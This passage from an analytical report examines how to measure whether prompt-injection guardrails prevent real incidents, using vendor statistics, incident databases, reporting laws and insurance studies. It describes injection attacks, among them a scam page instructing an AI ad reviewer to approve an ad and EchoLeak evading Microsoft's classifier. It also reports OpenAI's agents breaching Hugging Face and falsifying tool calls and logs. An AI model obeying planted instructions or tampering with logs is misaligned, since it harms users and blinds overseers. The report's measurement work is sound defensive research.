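Check Point Research does not report how many customers or prompts these figures cover, or the detector's false-positive rate. The missing false-positive rate is the most serious gap, because false alarms alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a detector splits each prompt into chunks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks. It would flag about 0.2% of harmless two-chunk prompts and about 1% of harmless ten-chunk prompts. If agents began to read longer documents in the spring, detections among long prompts could rise fivefold without any attacks.

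Check Point says that prompts grew longer as more customers used agents that read web pages and documents. It considers the rise consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat. That may be right, since indirect injections would be in those same pages and documents. To find out, the company could have people label a few hundred randomly chosen detections from March and from May.

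A second figure is about data leaks. Check Point Research found that the share of "high-risk" prompts, which contain sensitive data, doubled from 2% to 4% between October 2025 and May 2026. Check Point explains in a post about the report that most of these prompts come from ordinary, approved use, in which employees share more than they realise. They are neither attacks nor confirmed leaks. The doubling may partly reflect rounding. *One in 44 GenAI prompts risks a data leak*, from BetaNews, puts Check Point's October figure at 1 in 44, or 2.3%, which would make the rise to 4% an increase of about three quarters.

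A change in the mix of customers could also change the average. Between January and May, 5.91% of prompts from business-services companies were high-risk, compared with 0.65% from information-technology companies. If a vendor had customers only in these two industries, and the business-services share of prompts grew from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 1.7% to 3.8% without any company behaving differently. A changing mix of industries probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate within business services also rose, from 5.50% to 6.98%. But the set of companies within that industry may have changed too.

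Check Point Research also reports that between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one high-risk prompt each month. Percentages this high are almost inevitable given the other numbers. The average user sent 70 prompts in May. At the average high-risk rate of 3.45%, that user would have a 91% chance of sending at least one high-risk prompt, if the prompts were independent. Any organisation with dozens of users would be almost certain to have one, so the percentages are a poor measure of how careful organisations are.

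Denominators can become unclear when one company cites another's data. For example, Check Point writes that a study scanned 1.2 billion addresses and found about 15,300 injections. This is Khodayari and colleagues' combined total, which includes the preselected snapshots.

Some vendors publish examples instead of rates. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live injections found by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Their aims include committing financial fraud, stealing access keys and destroying data. These cases show that such attacks exist, but not how common they are or whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

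Unit 42 describes prompt injections that its parent company's products found on live websites, including one on a scam page that told an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. It concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. But it has little visibility into which injections succeed, so it grades severity by what the attacker wanted, and a "critical" rating means that the attack would be very damaging if it worked. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in use.

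AI developers could fill some of these gaps because they operate both the model and its filters. They can see whether the model followed an injected instruction, which a scan of websites can't show. Google writes that it can identify and neutralise threats before they affect users, but its account of the web scan doesn't report how many inputs Gemini's filters flag, how many of those are false alarms or how many attacks Google has confirmed. A useful report would give all three counts for the same period, along with the total number of inputs.

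### From blocks to prevented harm

Even a precise count of blocks isn't a count of prevented incidents. Suppose a guardrail blocks 10,000 inputs in a month. The inputs to the following calculation are illustrative, although the 8% matches the highest rate in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment:

1. If 5% of the blocks were real attacks, the guardrail stopped 500 attacks.
2. If the model would have obeyed 8% of those, 40 would have changed what it did.
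3. If 10% of those could have reached a consequential tool, such as one that sends email or moves money, the guardrail prevented 4 harmful actions.

As a formula:

harmful actions prevented = blocks × share that are attacks × share the model would obey × share that reach a consequential tool

The result is one harmful action prevented for every 2,500 blocks, but it is very sensitive to each input. If the model would have obeyed only 0.6% of the attacks (the rate for closed-source models in the same experiment), the guardrail prevented 0.3 harmful actions, or one for every 33,000 blocks. The vendor would report 10,000 blocks in both cases.

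Each share has to apply to the inputs left over from the previous step. If the injections that the guardrail blocks are unusually crude, multiplying by a model's average compliance with all injections would be wrong, because the model would probably have ignored most of the blocked ones anyway.

Four harmful actions may also amount to fewer than four incidents. An attacker who sends the same instruction four times may cause only one incident, and a bank or mail server might have stopped some of the actions. If an attacker responds to a block by rewriting the email, and the new version gets through, the guardrail has only delayed the harm.

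Block counts also rise when a detector gets worse and raises more false alarms. In the example, 9,500 of the blocks were false alarms. If an update doubled the false alarms and changed nothing else, the guardrail would record 19,500 blocks and still prevent 4 harmful actions. Repeated visits to the same page also inflate the count. Khodayari and colleagues used the Internet Archive to check earlier copies of the pages with injections, and about two thirds of the copies from a year before already contained one. If an agent checked such a page every hour, the guardrail would record about 8,800 blocks a year from one piece of text that perhaps no model would obey.

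A company can replace some of the guesses with measurements. If people label a random sample of 400 blocks and find 20 real attacks, the share of all blocks that were real attacks is probably between 3% and 8%. The company can then replay those attacks in an isolated copy of the system, with the guardrail off, and see what the agent does. This is better than multiplying separate averages because it tests the attacks that the guardrail stopped. The copy needs realistic data and permissions, and the company needs to replay each attack several times because a model may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

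### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a guardrail records its verdict on each input but blocks nothing. Meta's AgentDojo test worked similarly, with scanners judging recordings of simulated tasks. In a live system, a company can use shadow mode to count the inputs the guardrail would block, and people can label a sample of them to estimate how many are false alarms. The company can also compare two products on the same traffic without relying on either vendor's benchmark.

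A company that runs a guardrail in shadow mode, where it flags attacks but doesn't block them, can see what happens to the attacks it flags. Suppose the company has three incidents in a year, and in two of them the guardrail flagged the malicious input before any damage occurred. Blocking would probably have prevented those two. For that company and that year, the record comes close to showing how many incidents would have happened without the tool, which is usually unknown.

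But with only two incidents, the expected yearly number could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, assuming incidents occur independently. Most companies would also have to wait decades for even two, at the 2% yearly rate used earlier. If someone notices a flagged attack in progress, letting it continue for the sake of the measurement would be hard to justify. A company could limit the exercise to agents that can't do much damage, but those agents are unlikely to have incidents worth preventing.

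Shadow mode is poor at finding attacks that the detector misses. In the earlier example, a million documents contained ten attacks, and the detector caught eight. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents chosen at random from the roughly 990,000 that the detector did not flag would have only about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two missed attacks. The company would therefore learn almost nothing about the true-positive rate, although it would learn a lot about false alarms.

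People also behave differently when the tool starts to block. A user whose harmless request is blocked will rephrase it, which creates more inputs and perhaps more false alarms. An attacker whose email is blocked may try another route. In shadow mode the tool blocks nothing, so the attacker has no reason to adapt, and the results may overstate how much the tool would prevent once it is switched on.

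### Planted test attacks

A company can measure missed attacks by sending test attacks to its own system. For example, it could send its email agent messages with a hidden instruction to forward a made-up invoice to an address it controls. The company knows how many messages it sent, so it can calculate what share the guardrail caught. The test uses the company's own settings, so it would also show if somebody had turned off the check on tool calls.

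If the planted message contains a unique marker, the company can follow it further along the chain from attempt to harm. According to Trackr.live, Wang and Zhang did this in a laboratory, tracing a secret token through 950 runs with five models. They recorded whether the token reached the model and whether the model saved it, passed it on and acted on it. The token reached all five models, but one never wrote an injection to the agent's memory in 164 attempts, while another passed it on 53% of the time. In a live system, a company could use the same method to find out whether the guardrail, the model or a missing permission stopped the attack.

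Results from planted attacks should be read with the same caution as results from a small benchmark. If the guardrail catches 90 of 100 planted attacks, it probably catches between 83% and 95% of attacks of that kind. If it catches all 100, it could still miss up to 3%. The planted messages should look like the company's ordinary mail, and the people who handle alerts should not be warned about them. Otherwise, the results may reflect how well staff recognise a test.

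The results can also help estimate how many real attacks a company receives. If people find 500 real attacks among the flagged inputs, and the guardrail catches 80% of planted ones, the true total is about 625. But this assumes that planted and real attacks are equally hard to catch. If the guardrail catches only 40% of the real ones, the total is 1,250, and the company has missed 750 attacks instead of 125. Those 750 wouldn't appear in the guardrail's logs, so the company would know about them only if it noticed the damage.

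## Public incident records and reports on single incidents

A damaging attack may enter a public record if the company notices the damage and somebody reports it. These records describe actual harm, which web scans and block counts don't. But most entries don't involve the attacks that guardrails target, and the few that do seldom describe the victim's safeguards.

### How the databases collect cases

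The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit news articles and other accounts, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include the case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this process gives better records than an automated one, but it is slow and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

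The editors merge articles about the same event into one entry, so the count depends on what they treat as one event. For example, they could count the sexualised images of real people produced by xAI's Grok chatbot as one incident or many thousands. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 of these images an hour around the start of 2026.

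The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that is almost fully automated. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which plausibly could have. The models then classify the individual articles, and if the results differ from the event's label, the event takes the majority label. Another model compares each new case with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, to avoid counting it twice.

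OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that articles published more than four days after an event will probably appear as a separate event. A breach that produces new revelations for a month could therefore add several entries to the monitor. The OECD also doesn't check whether the articles are accurate.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, about 30 a month. Stanford HAI puts the OECD monitor's six-month average at 326 a month, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. A more than tenfold difference between two counts of "AI incidents" suggests that neither is close to complete.

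Public incident records and reports on single incidents both depend mainly on the press, so they miss attacks that never become public. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, tries to collect information about these attacks through a confidential scheme. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of trusted contributors who report incidents and receive anonymised data about other members' incidents. An organisation gets access to the data in exchange for submitting an incident of its own (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). The scheme focuses on details that matter for defence, such as the affected AI components, the attacker and how the victim detected the attack.

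These reports could be much more useful for judging guardrails than news articles, but only members can see them. MITRE's May 2026 progress report, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), mentions more than 20 new public case studies but not how many confidential reports have been submitted. The public case studies can't be used to count incidents either, because MITRE includes realistic exercises in which testers act as attackers.

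Some vendors also mix tests with incidents. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* includes an August 2026 entry on laboratory attacks that used poisoned logs to manipulate AI agents. The entry is a useful warning, but counting it as an incident would overstate how often companies are harmed.

### How few entries a guardrail could have prevented

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 new incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Much of this increase came from fraud and deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by type of risk, attributes 35% of all entries, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 entries about malicious actors, 329 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

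A guardrail around a company's own chatbot or agent can't prevent most of these incidents. If a criminal fakes a chief executive's voice with a separate tool and persuades an employee to transfer money, the request never passes through the company's guardrail. A guardrail on the voice tool might block the recording, but the criminal could look for a tool without one. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, so often nobody could say whose guardrail should have prevented the incident.

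The same classification gives a rough upper limit on the number of relevant entries. The AI Incident Database lists 76 entries under "Privacy & Security", compared with 283 for malicious actors, 261 for system failures, 219 for discrimination and toxicity, and 109 for misinformation. Privacy and security entries make up 8% of these five categories, and slightly less of all seven. At 8%, about 29 of the 362 incidents in 2025 would fall into this category.

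Even 29 is probably too many, because the category includes privacy violations with no attacker. If half of the 29 were attacks on AI systems, about 15 would remain, and some of those would not have involved the model's inputs or outputs. However, the listing covers many years, and the share may have risen as more companies use agents. The entries on malicious actors will also include some jailbreaks.

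In the earlier examples, detecting a 50% reduction took about 70 incidents in groups of companies that researchers had followed from the start. At 15 to 29 incidents a year, the whole database would take two and a half to five years to collect that many. It still wouldn't show how many companies had a guardrail and how many didn't, so even 70 good entries would not give an incident rate.

The classification is also uncertain because a language model assigned the labels. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared its labels with human reviewers' labels on ten incidents. Even if the reviewers had agreed with the model on all ten, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%. The sample contained one incident from each of the seven categories and a second from each of the three largest, so only one of the ten was about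 privacy and security. If the model wrongly put 3% of the other 872 entries into that category, about a third of its 76 entries wouldn't belong there.

### Why the count can rise without more danger

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm reaches the record:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

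The count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If use had grown by 30% and the share of incidents recorded by 20%, the count would have risen by 56% with no change in the risk of each use. If use had grown by more than 30%, the count could have risen by 55% even as each use became safer.

All three factors probably change. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise to wider deployment, which exposes more people to errors. Neither source estimates the size of the effect.

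Journalists also lose interest in some subjects. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that robots were prominent in its reports from 2015 to 2018, but that coverage of them then fell considerably while coverage of self-driving cars grew. Robots may have become safer, or they may have become less newsworthy. Journalists could lose interest in prompt injection too. They would probably report on the first company to lose money to an injected email, but might not report on the five-hundredth. Recorded incidents would then fall even as the attacks spread, and a vendor could credit the fall to guardrails.

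Looking at shares instead of totals avoids some of this. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of media coverage, so general growth in reporting about AI makes no difference. But because shares must add up to 100%, one can fall even when the number of cases behind it stays the same. If a database recorded 30 attacks on AI systems in each of two years while its total rose from 233 to 362, their share would fall from 13% to 8%.

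Public incident records lack a measure of exposure. Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, made this point by comparing AI with aviation in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Governments record air accidents and know how many miles aircraft fly, so they can calculate the risk per mile. For agents, the equivalent might be incidents per million tasks, with separate figures for agents that can send email or move money. Model developers and cloud companies could count the tasks, but no public count exists.

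### Why companies stay silent

The companies that run AI systems know the most about what went wrong, but they contribute little to public databases. McGregor blames liability in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026). A plaintiff has to show harm to win damages, and an incident report describes harm in writing. American courts can require a company to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit, so a frank account of what failed and why may become evidence against the company that wrote it.

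McGregor thinks this risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other cases waiting on the outcome. Plaintiffs have also brought product liability claims against OpenAI. Companies do keep bug reports, user complaints and lists of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

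People disagree about whether reporting incidents increases legal risk. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that reporting reduces the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that reporting could invite lawsuits and that broad requirements might produce a lot of information of little use.

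Both views could be right, since a record helps a company that fixed the problem and hurts one that didn't. This is a problem for anyone who studies guardrails, because the most informative records may also be the most damaging in court. For example, researchers could learn a lot about how a guardrail works in practice from a record showing that it flagged an email and nobody looked at the alert for four hours, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same record against the company.

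McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This might make products safer, but it would keep the details inside the company, so outsiders would be no better able to compare companies with and without a guardrail.

McGregor recommends that governments start by recording security incidents. Governments have decades of experience with vulnerability catalogues, and most people accept that sharing security data serves companies as well as the public. Collecting data on harmful products is politically much harder because it may increase the liabilities of powerful companies. McGregor wants the security records labelled "AI security incidents" so that nobody mistakes them for a count of all AI harms.

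Security catalogues mostly record vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit, rather than the security incidents that guardrails might prevent. A catalogue could list 500 ways to inject instructions into email agents without any company having lost anything.

Reporting forms designed for AI harms have the opposite gap. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined the OECD's common reporting format and found 29 fields on matters such as who was harmed and how badly, but none about the attacker or their abilities. They also point out that outsiders often can't reproduce an attack on an AI system without access to the model or data, which the owner may want to keep secret. A guardrail vendor may therefore learn that its product missed an attack but be unable to find out why.

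### What the law requires

The reporting laws would fill few of these gaps. As McGregor and Booth both note, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 cover only the most serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and H.R. 9333, which Representative Ross introduced in the US House in June 2026, would create a voluntary scheme:

| Law or bill | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Must it name the safeguards in place? |
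|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Authorities | Not explicitly |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury after theft or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A state office, which publishes only anonymised summaries | No |
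| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents, much as in California | A state office | No |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Volunteers | Criteria that the scheme would still have to develop | A national database, with rules on publication left open | No |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and New York gives them 72 hours after they establish that one has occurred, but both states set a high threshold for what must be reported. If the email agent from the earlier example forwards a company's invoices and the company loses $50,000, neither state's law requires anyone to report it. The company may have to report a leak of personal data under data protection law, but that would not put the case in a public record of attacks on AI systems.

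The reporting duties also fall mainly on developers of frontier models, but their customers usually install the guardrails, connect the agent to a mailbox and decide what it can do. In the EU, the duties on high-risk systems would reach further, but the Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, the Act will presumably produce few reports about such systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Bieringer and colleagues criticise this duty because it defines incidents by their harm rather than by the security failure that caused them.

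H.R. 9333 comes closer to McGregor's proposal but mostly covers flaws. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone had bad intentions or suffered harm. A prompt that gets past a detector in a test would therefore count as a flaw.

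The amendment would do less about incidents. NIST would invite companies, researchers and others to consider a voluntary process for tracking them, agree on definitions and assess whether the tracking is worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years. Even if the bill passed soon, it might not produce useful incident data before 2030.

Other members of Congress want to make reporting mandatory. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce. That includes thefts of model weights and models that resist shutdown, but apparently not an ordinary data leak at a customer. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports, and it would replace the state laws on frontier models.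 According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act was still waiting for a committee hearing in September and would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

### How late and incomplete disclosures are

Without a common standard, companies decide for themselves what to disclose and when. Manifold Security's ledger lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an AI agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures (about 14) gave the full root cause, and 12% (about 7) gave the exact model and version.

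Manifold sells software that watches what agents do, as SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026) explains, so it benefits if agents seem poorly monitored. But others can easily check the missing details, and the 70 days may well be an underestimate. The ledger ran to 30 October 2026, so it could include an incident that began on 1 September only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. It leaves out recent incidents that companies took longer to disclose, and all incidents that they never disclose.

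Some delay is reasonable, because a company may need to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the right time depends on the type of incident and how long the repair takes, but he considered 70 days too long. During the delay, attackers can use the same method against other companies, and guardrail vendors can't add that method to their tests.

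The date of disclosure is not always clear either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills:

| Event | Date | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 11 July | 0 |
| Attack ends | 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
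| OpenAI and outside reviewers publish detailed reports | 26 August | 46 |

The time to disclosure was 5 days if a short notice from the victim counts as disclosure, and 46 days if only an account of how the attack happened counts. The median over many incidents could therefore change a lot depending on the definition. Only the account is of much use to someone who wants to know whether a safeguard failed.

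The public learned of this breach before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. A record based only on the developer's own monitoring would have had no entry for the first week. The agents also faked tool calls and manipulated log files, according to a letter from ten members of Congress described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. If an agent can edit the logs that a guardrail relies on, investigators may not be able to reconstruct what data the guardrail received, so the logs need to be stored where the agent can't write to them.

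### What a report would have to contain

A report that "an AI agent leaked customer data" doesn't show whether a guardrail failed. The company may not have had one, or the attack may have taken a route the guardrail didn't cover. The guardrail may also have processed the attack without detecting it, or raised an alert that didn't lead to the attack being stopped.

Guardrails are irrelevant to some AI security incidents. Colter and colleagues describe one involving Ray, a software framework that companies use to run AI workloads on many machines. One of Ray's interfaces did not check whether a user had permission to submit jobs, and for seven months attackers used it to steal sensitive information and computing power. One estimate put the cost to users at almost $1 billion. The case belongs in any database of AI security incidents because the attackers targeted AI infrastructure. But they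 didn't need to manipulate a model, so a detector that scans prompts and tool outputs would have had nothing to flag. Counting victims that had guardrails as guardrail failures would make the tools look less effective than they are.

EchoLeak is a case where guardrails were present but failed. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that an email with planted instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out data from a user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had a classifier for such instructions, but the email got past it because it read like a message to a human colleague. Restrictions on links and images meant to keep the data from leaving also had gaps. The disclosure is useful because it identifies each safeguard and explains how the attack got past it.

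However, Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. In the terms used here, it was a successful attack in a test, not an incident. Researchers who find a flaw want to explain it in detail, while a company that has lost data has reasons not to. So the best descriptions of how guardrails fail may come from cases where nobody was harmed, which can't show how often such failures lead to harm.

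Alerts that analysts read too late are harder to classify, because the tool detected the attack but didn't prevent the loss. Suppose an agent reads a document with a planted instruction at 10:00, and the guardrail flags it immediately. At 10:01, the agent uploads a customer list to the attacker's server. An analyst doesn't open the alert until 14:00.

A reader would need to know whether the company had set the guardrail to block or only to raise alerts, and why, in order to judge it. If the company had turned blocking off because of false alarms, the detector's false-positive rate contributed to the loss, even though it recognised this attack. A better detector wouldn't have helped if the company had never turned blocking on.

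A report would therefore need different details depending on what part the guardrail played:

| What the guardrail did | What the report has to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it was absent | The system had no guardrail, or somebody had switched off the relevant check |
| Nothing, because it was irrelevant | The attack never passed through a point that a guardrail could check |
| Missed the attack | The input or tool call that it checked, its score, the threshold and the product's version |
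| Raised an alert but didn't stop the harm | The times of the alert and the harm, the blocking setting and who responded |
| Limited the harm | Which actions it blocked and which got through |

Each report should also give the model and version, the agent's permissions, how the company discovered the incident and what damage it caused. Publishing an exact threshold or the full text of an attack could help future attackers, so a company might share those details only with the vendor or a confidential scheme such as MITRE's.

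With such reports, researchers could learn something from incidents alone. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how well a vaccine works by comparing the share of patients who have had the vaccine with the share of the population who have. The same calculation would work for guardrails:

relative incident rate = [g / (1 − g)] / [a / (1 − a)]

Here g is the share of reported incidents in which the system had a guardrail, and a is the share of all comparable systems that have one. If 60% of email agents have a guardrail but only 40% of the incidents involve one, the relative rate is 0.44, so the incident rate is 56% lower for agents with a guardrail. If only 40% of agents have a guardrail, the same reports show no difference. Researchers would therefore need a good estimate of the share of systems with guardrails, and confounding and differences in the reporting rate could still bias the result.

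Estimating a guardrail's effect this way would also take far more reports than now exist. About seven reports in Manifold's ledger give the exact model and version. Suppose seven reports were detailed enough to use, and three of them involved a guardrail. The true share of incidents involving a guardrail could then be anywhere from 10% to 82%. If 60% of agents had a guardrail, that range would fit both a guardrail that prevents more than 90% of incidents and one that triples them.

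Incident records omit almost all of a guardrail's successes. If a guardrail stops an injected email, there is no victim and no news story, and usually nobody at the company looks at the blocked message. A tool that stopped 95 of 100 damaging attacks would appear in the public record only through the five it missed. Those five reports would look the same if the tool had faced only five attacks and missed them all, so someone who read only the reports might conclude that guardrails don't work.

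Companies can't usefully report every block, because most blocks may be false alarms. Jeanmarie suggests voluntary reports of near misses. For guardrails, a near miss could be an attack that a person has confirmed and that would have done damage if one particular safeguard had not stopped it. A company might be more willing to publish a near miss than a loss, since nobody can sue over harm that didn't happen. But companies and vendors would also want to publish their successes, so a collection of near misses could easily make guardrails look more effective than they are.

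## Comparisons between organisations with and without a control

To see a guardrail's successes as well as its failures, researchers have to count incidents at companies that use it and at similar companies that don't. For AI security tools, vendors and journalists often cite surveys instead, but these tend to cover only one group. Researchers in conventional security have compared organisations for years, and at least one team has run a large randomised trial.

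### What surveys count as an incident

In Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), 54% of organisations had confirmed an AI-related security incident. Another 24% suspected one but lacked the records to confirm it. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'* (2026) reports that the sample was 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals and that an "AI incident" could be anything from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot.

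The most common types of incident show how broad the definition is. Among respondents, 41% had discovered unauthorised use of AI tools, 37% reported attacks that used AI-generated content, such as phishing emails or deepfakes, and 32% reported leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services. A guardrail around a company's own agent would have prevented almost none of the incidents in the first two categories. The leaks could include attacks on such an agent, but they also include employees pasting customer lists into public chatbots. Half of the organisations with a confirmed incident called their worst one minor. The question apparently set no time limit, so the 54% isn't a yearly rate.

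Check Point also found that 24% of organisations had no AI-specific access controls, but the totals don't show whether those organisations had more incidents. The totals would be the same if all of them had an incident and 39% of the others did, or if none of them had one and 71% of the others did.

Even a direct comparison of companies with and without a control could mislead, because companies with better monitoring find more of their incidents. If better monitoring led companies to discover unapproved AI tools three times as often, it would seem to triple the number of incidents. This is a serious problem for Check Point's data, since only 5% of respondents said they had full visibility of the AI tools in use.

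### The missing half of the 97% figure

A more widely quoted figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, in which 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. TechTarget's *How to build AI security guardrails without blocking innovation*, for example, cites it before advising companies on guardrails.

The Ponemon Institute, which did the research for IBM, studied 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. About 78 of them (13%) reported a breach that involved an AI model or application, and about 76 of those lacked the controls. IBM does not say how many of the other organisations lacked them, so nobody can tell whether a lack of controls made an AI breach more likely.

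The usual way to compare the groups is an odds ratio. If a share a of the organisations with an AI breach lacked the controls, and a share b of the others did, then:

odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

A ratio above 1 means that AI breaches were more common among organisations without the controls. With a at 97%, the result depends entirely on the unknown b:

| Others that lacked the controls | Odds ratio | AI breaches were |
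|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | more common without the controls |
| 97% | 1.0 | equally common with and without them |
| 99% | 0.3 | less common without the controls |

All three values of b seem possible for 2024, when few companies had controls made for AI. Even if IBM had published b, the ratio would be very imprecise because only about two of the 78 organisations had the controls.

The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison of organisations with and without access controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of the 602 organisations in that year's study had a security incident involving an AI model or application. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, while 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the 92%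 and 40% figures describe the same controls, about 49% of the organisations without an AI breach had them, compared with 8% of those with one. The odds ratio is then about 11, which looks like strong evidence that the controls work.

But the two figures may not describe the same controls, because one counts organisations without "proper" controls and the other counts those without any. An organisation that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls weren't proper. Suppose access controls had no effect, so that 60% of organisations had none, whether or not they had an AI breach. If four fifths of the breached organisations that did have controls judged them inadequate afterwards, 92% of all breached organisations would say they lacked proper controls. The published figures are therefore consistent with both a very large effect and no effect.

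Emerging Europe points out that Ponemon chose organisations by judgement, not at random, that the organisations reported their own failures, and that IBM sells access-control products. The study included only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach. It uses "access controls" to mean measures such as multi-factor authentication and limits on what each role can reach, so even a real effect would not be evidence about a detector that scans prompts.

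In IBM's 2026 study, breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, and $5.93 million at those that used none. IBM calls the difference a saving, but the study didn't adjust for how good the organisations' security was in other ways.

Average cost per breach is also the wrong measure for a tool meant to prevent breaches. Suppose that without the tool, a group of companies would have eight breaches costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each, an average of $2.8 million. If the tool prevents four of the small ones, total losses fall from $28 million to $24 million, but the average cost per breach rises to $4 million. In a study of breached organisations, the tool would appear to make breaches more expensive.

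### Eighteen studies of conventional security

Better comparisons exist for older security measures. The meta-review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, by Woods and Seymour, collects 18 of them, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. To be included, a study had to meet three criteria:

- its data came from real systems exposed to real attackers;
- it tested security controls, procedures or technologies;
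- its outcome mattered to the organisation as a whole, such as an insurance claim or a ransomware attack.

None of the evidence on guardrails described so far would qualify for Woods and Seymour's review. Benchmarks don't involve real attackers. Vendors' block counts come from real systems, but a block isn't an outcome that matters to the organisation. For the same reason, the review excludes studies of whether antivirus software detects particular malware.

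The meta-review's most direct comparison of controls comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later insurance claims. A value of 2 means that companies with the control were half as likely to make a claim:

| Control | Marsh's value | Implied reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing services and settings that attackers could use) | 5.58 | 82% |
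| Managing privileged access, such as administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

The differences Marsh found for the six controls can't all be separate causal effects. If they were, a company with all six would have about 1/144 of the claims of a company with none. Marsh tested each control on its own, so a well-run company that had all six would make every one of them look more effective. The order of the list may still be informative, especially since other studies also found that reducing the number of ways into a network was associated with fewer incidents. Fast installation of security updates came second across the studies.

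An Israeli study tested six simple controls together, including strong passwords and up-to-date software. Among organisations without them, 80% reported an attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of those with them. Because the study tested the controls together, it doesn't show which of them mattered, and both the controls and the attacks were self-reported.

### Claims rates for email and VPN products

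Insurers have also compared named products. At-Bay, a cyber insurer, found that 0.19% of customers who ran their own Microsoft Exchange email server made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. The rate for all customers was 0.12%.

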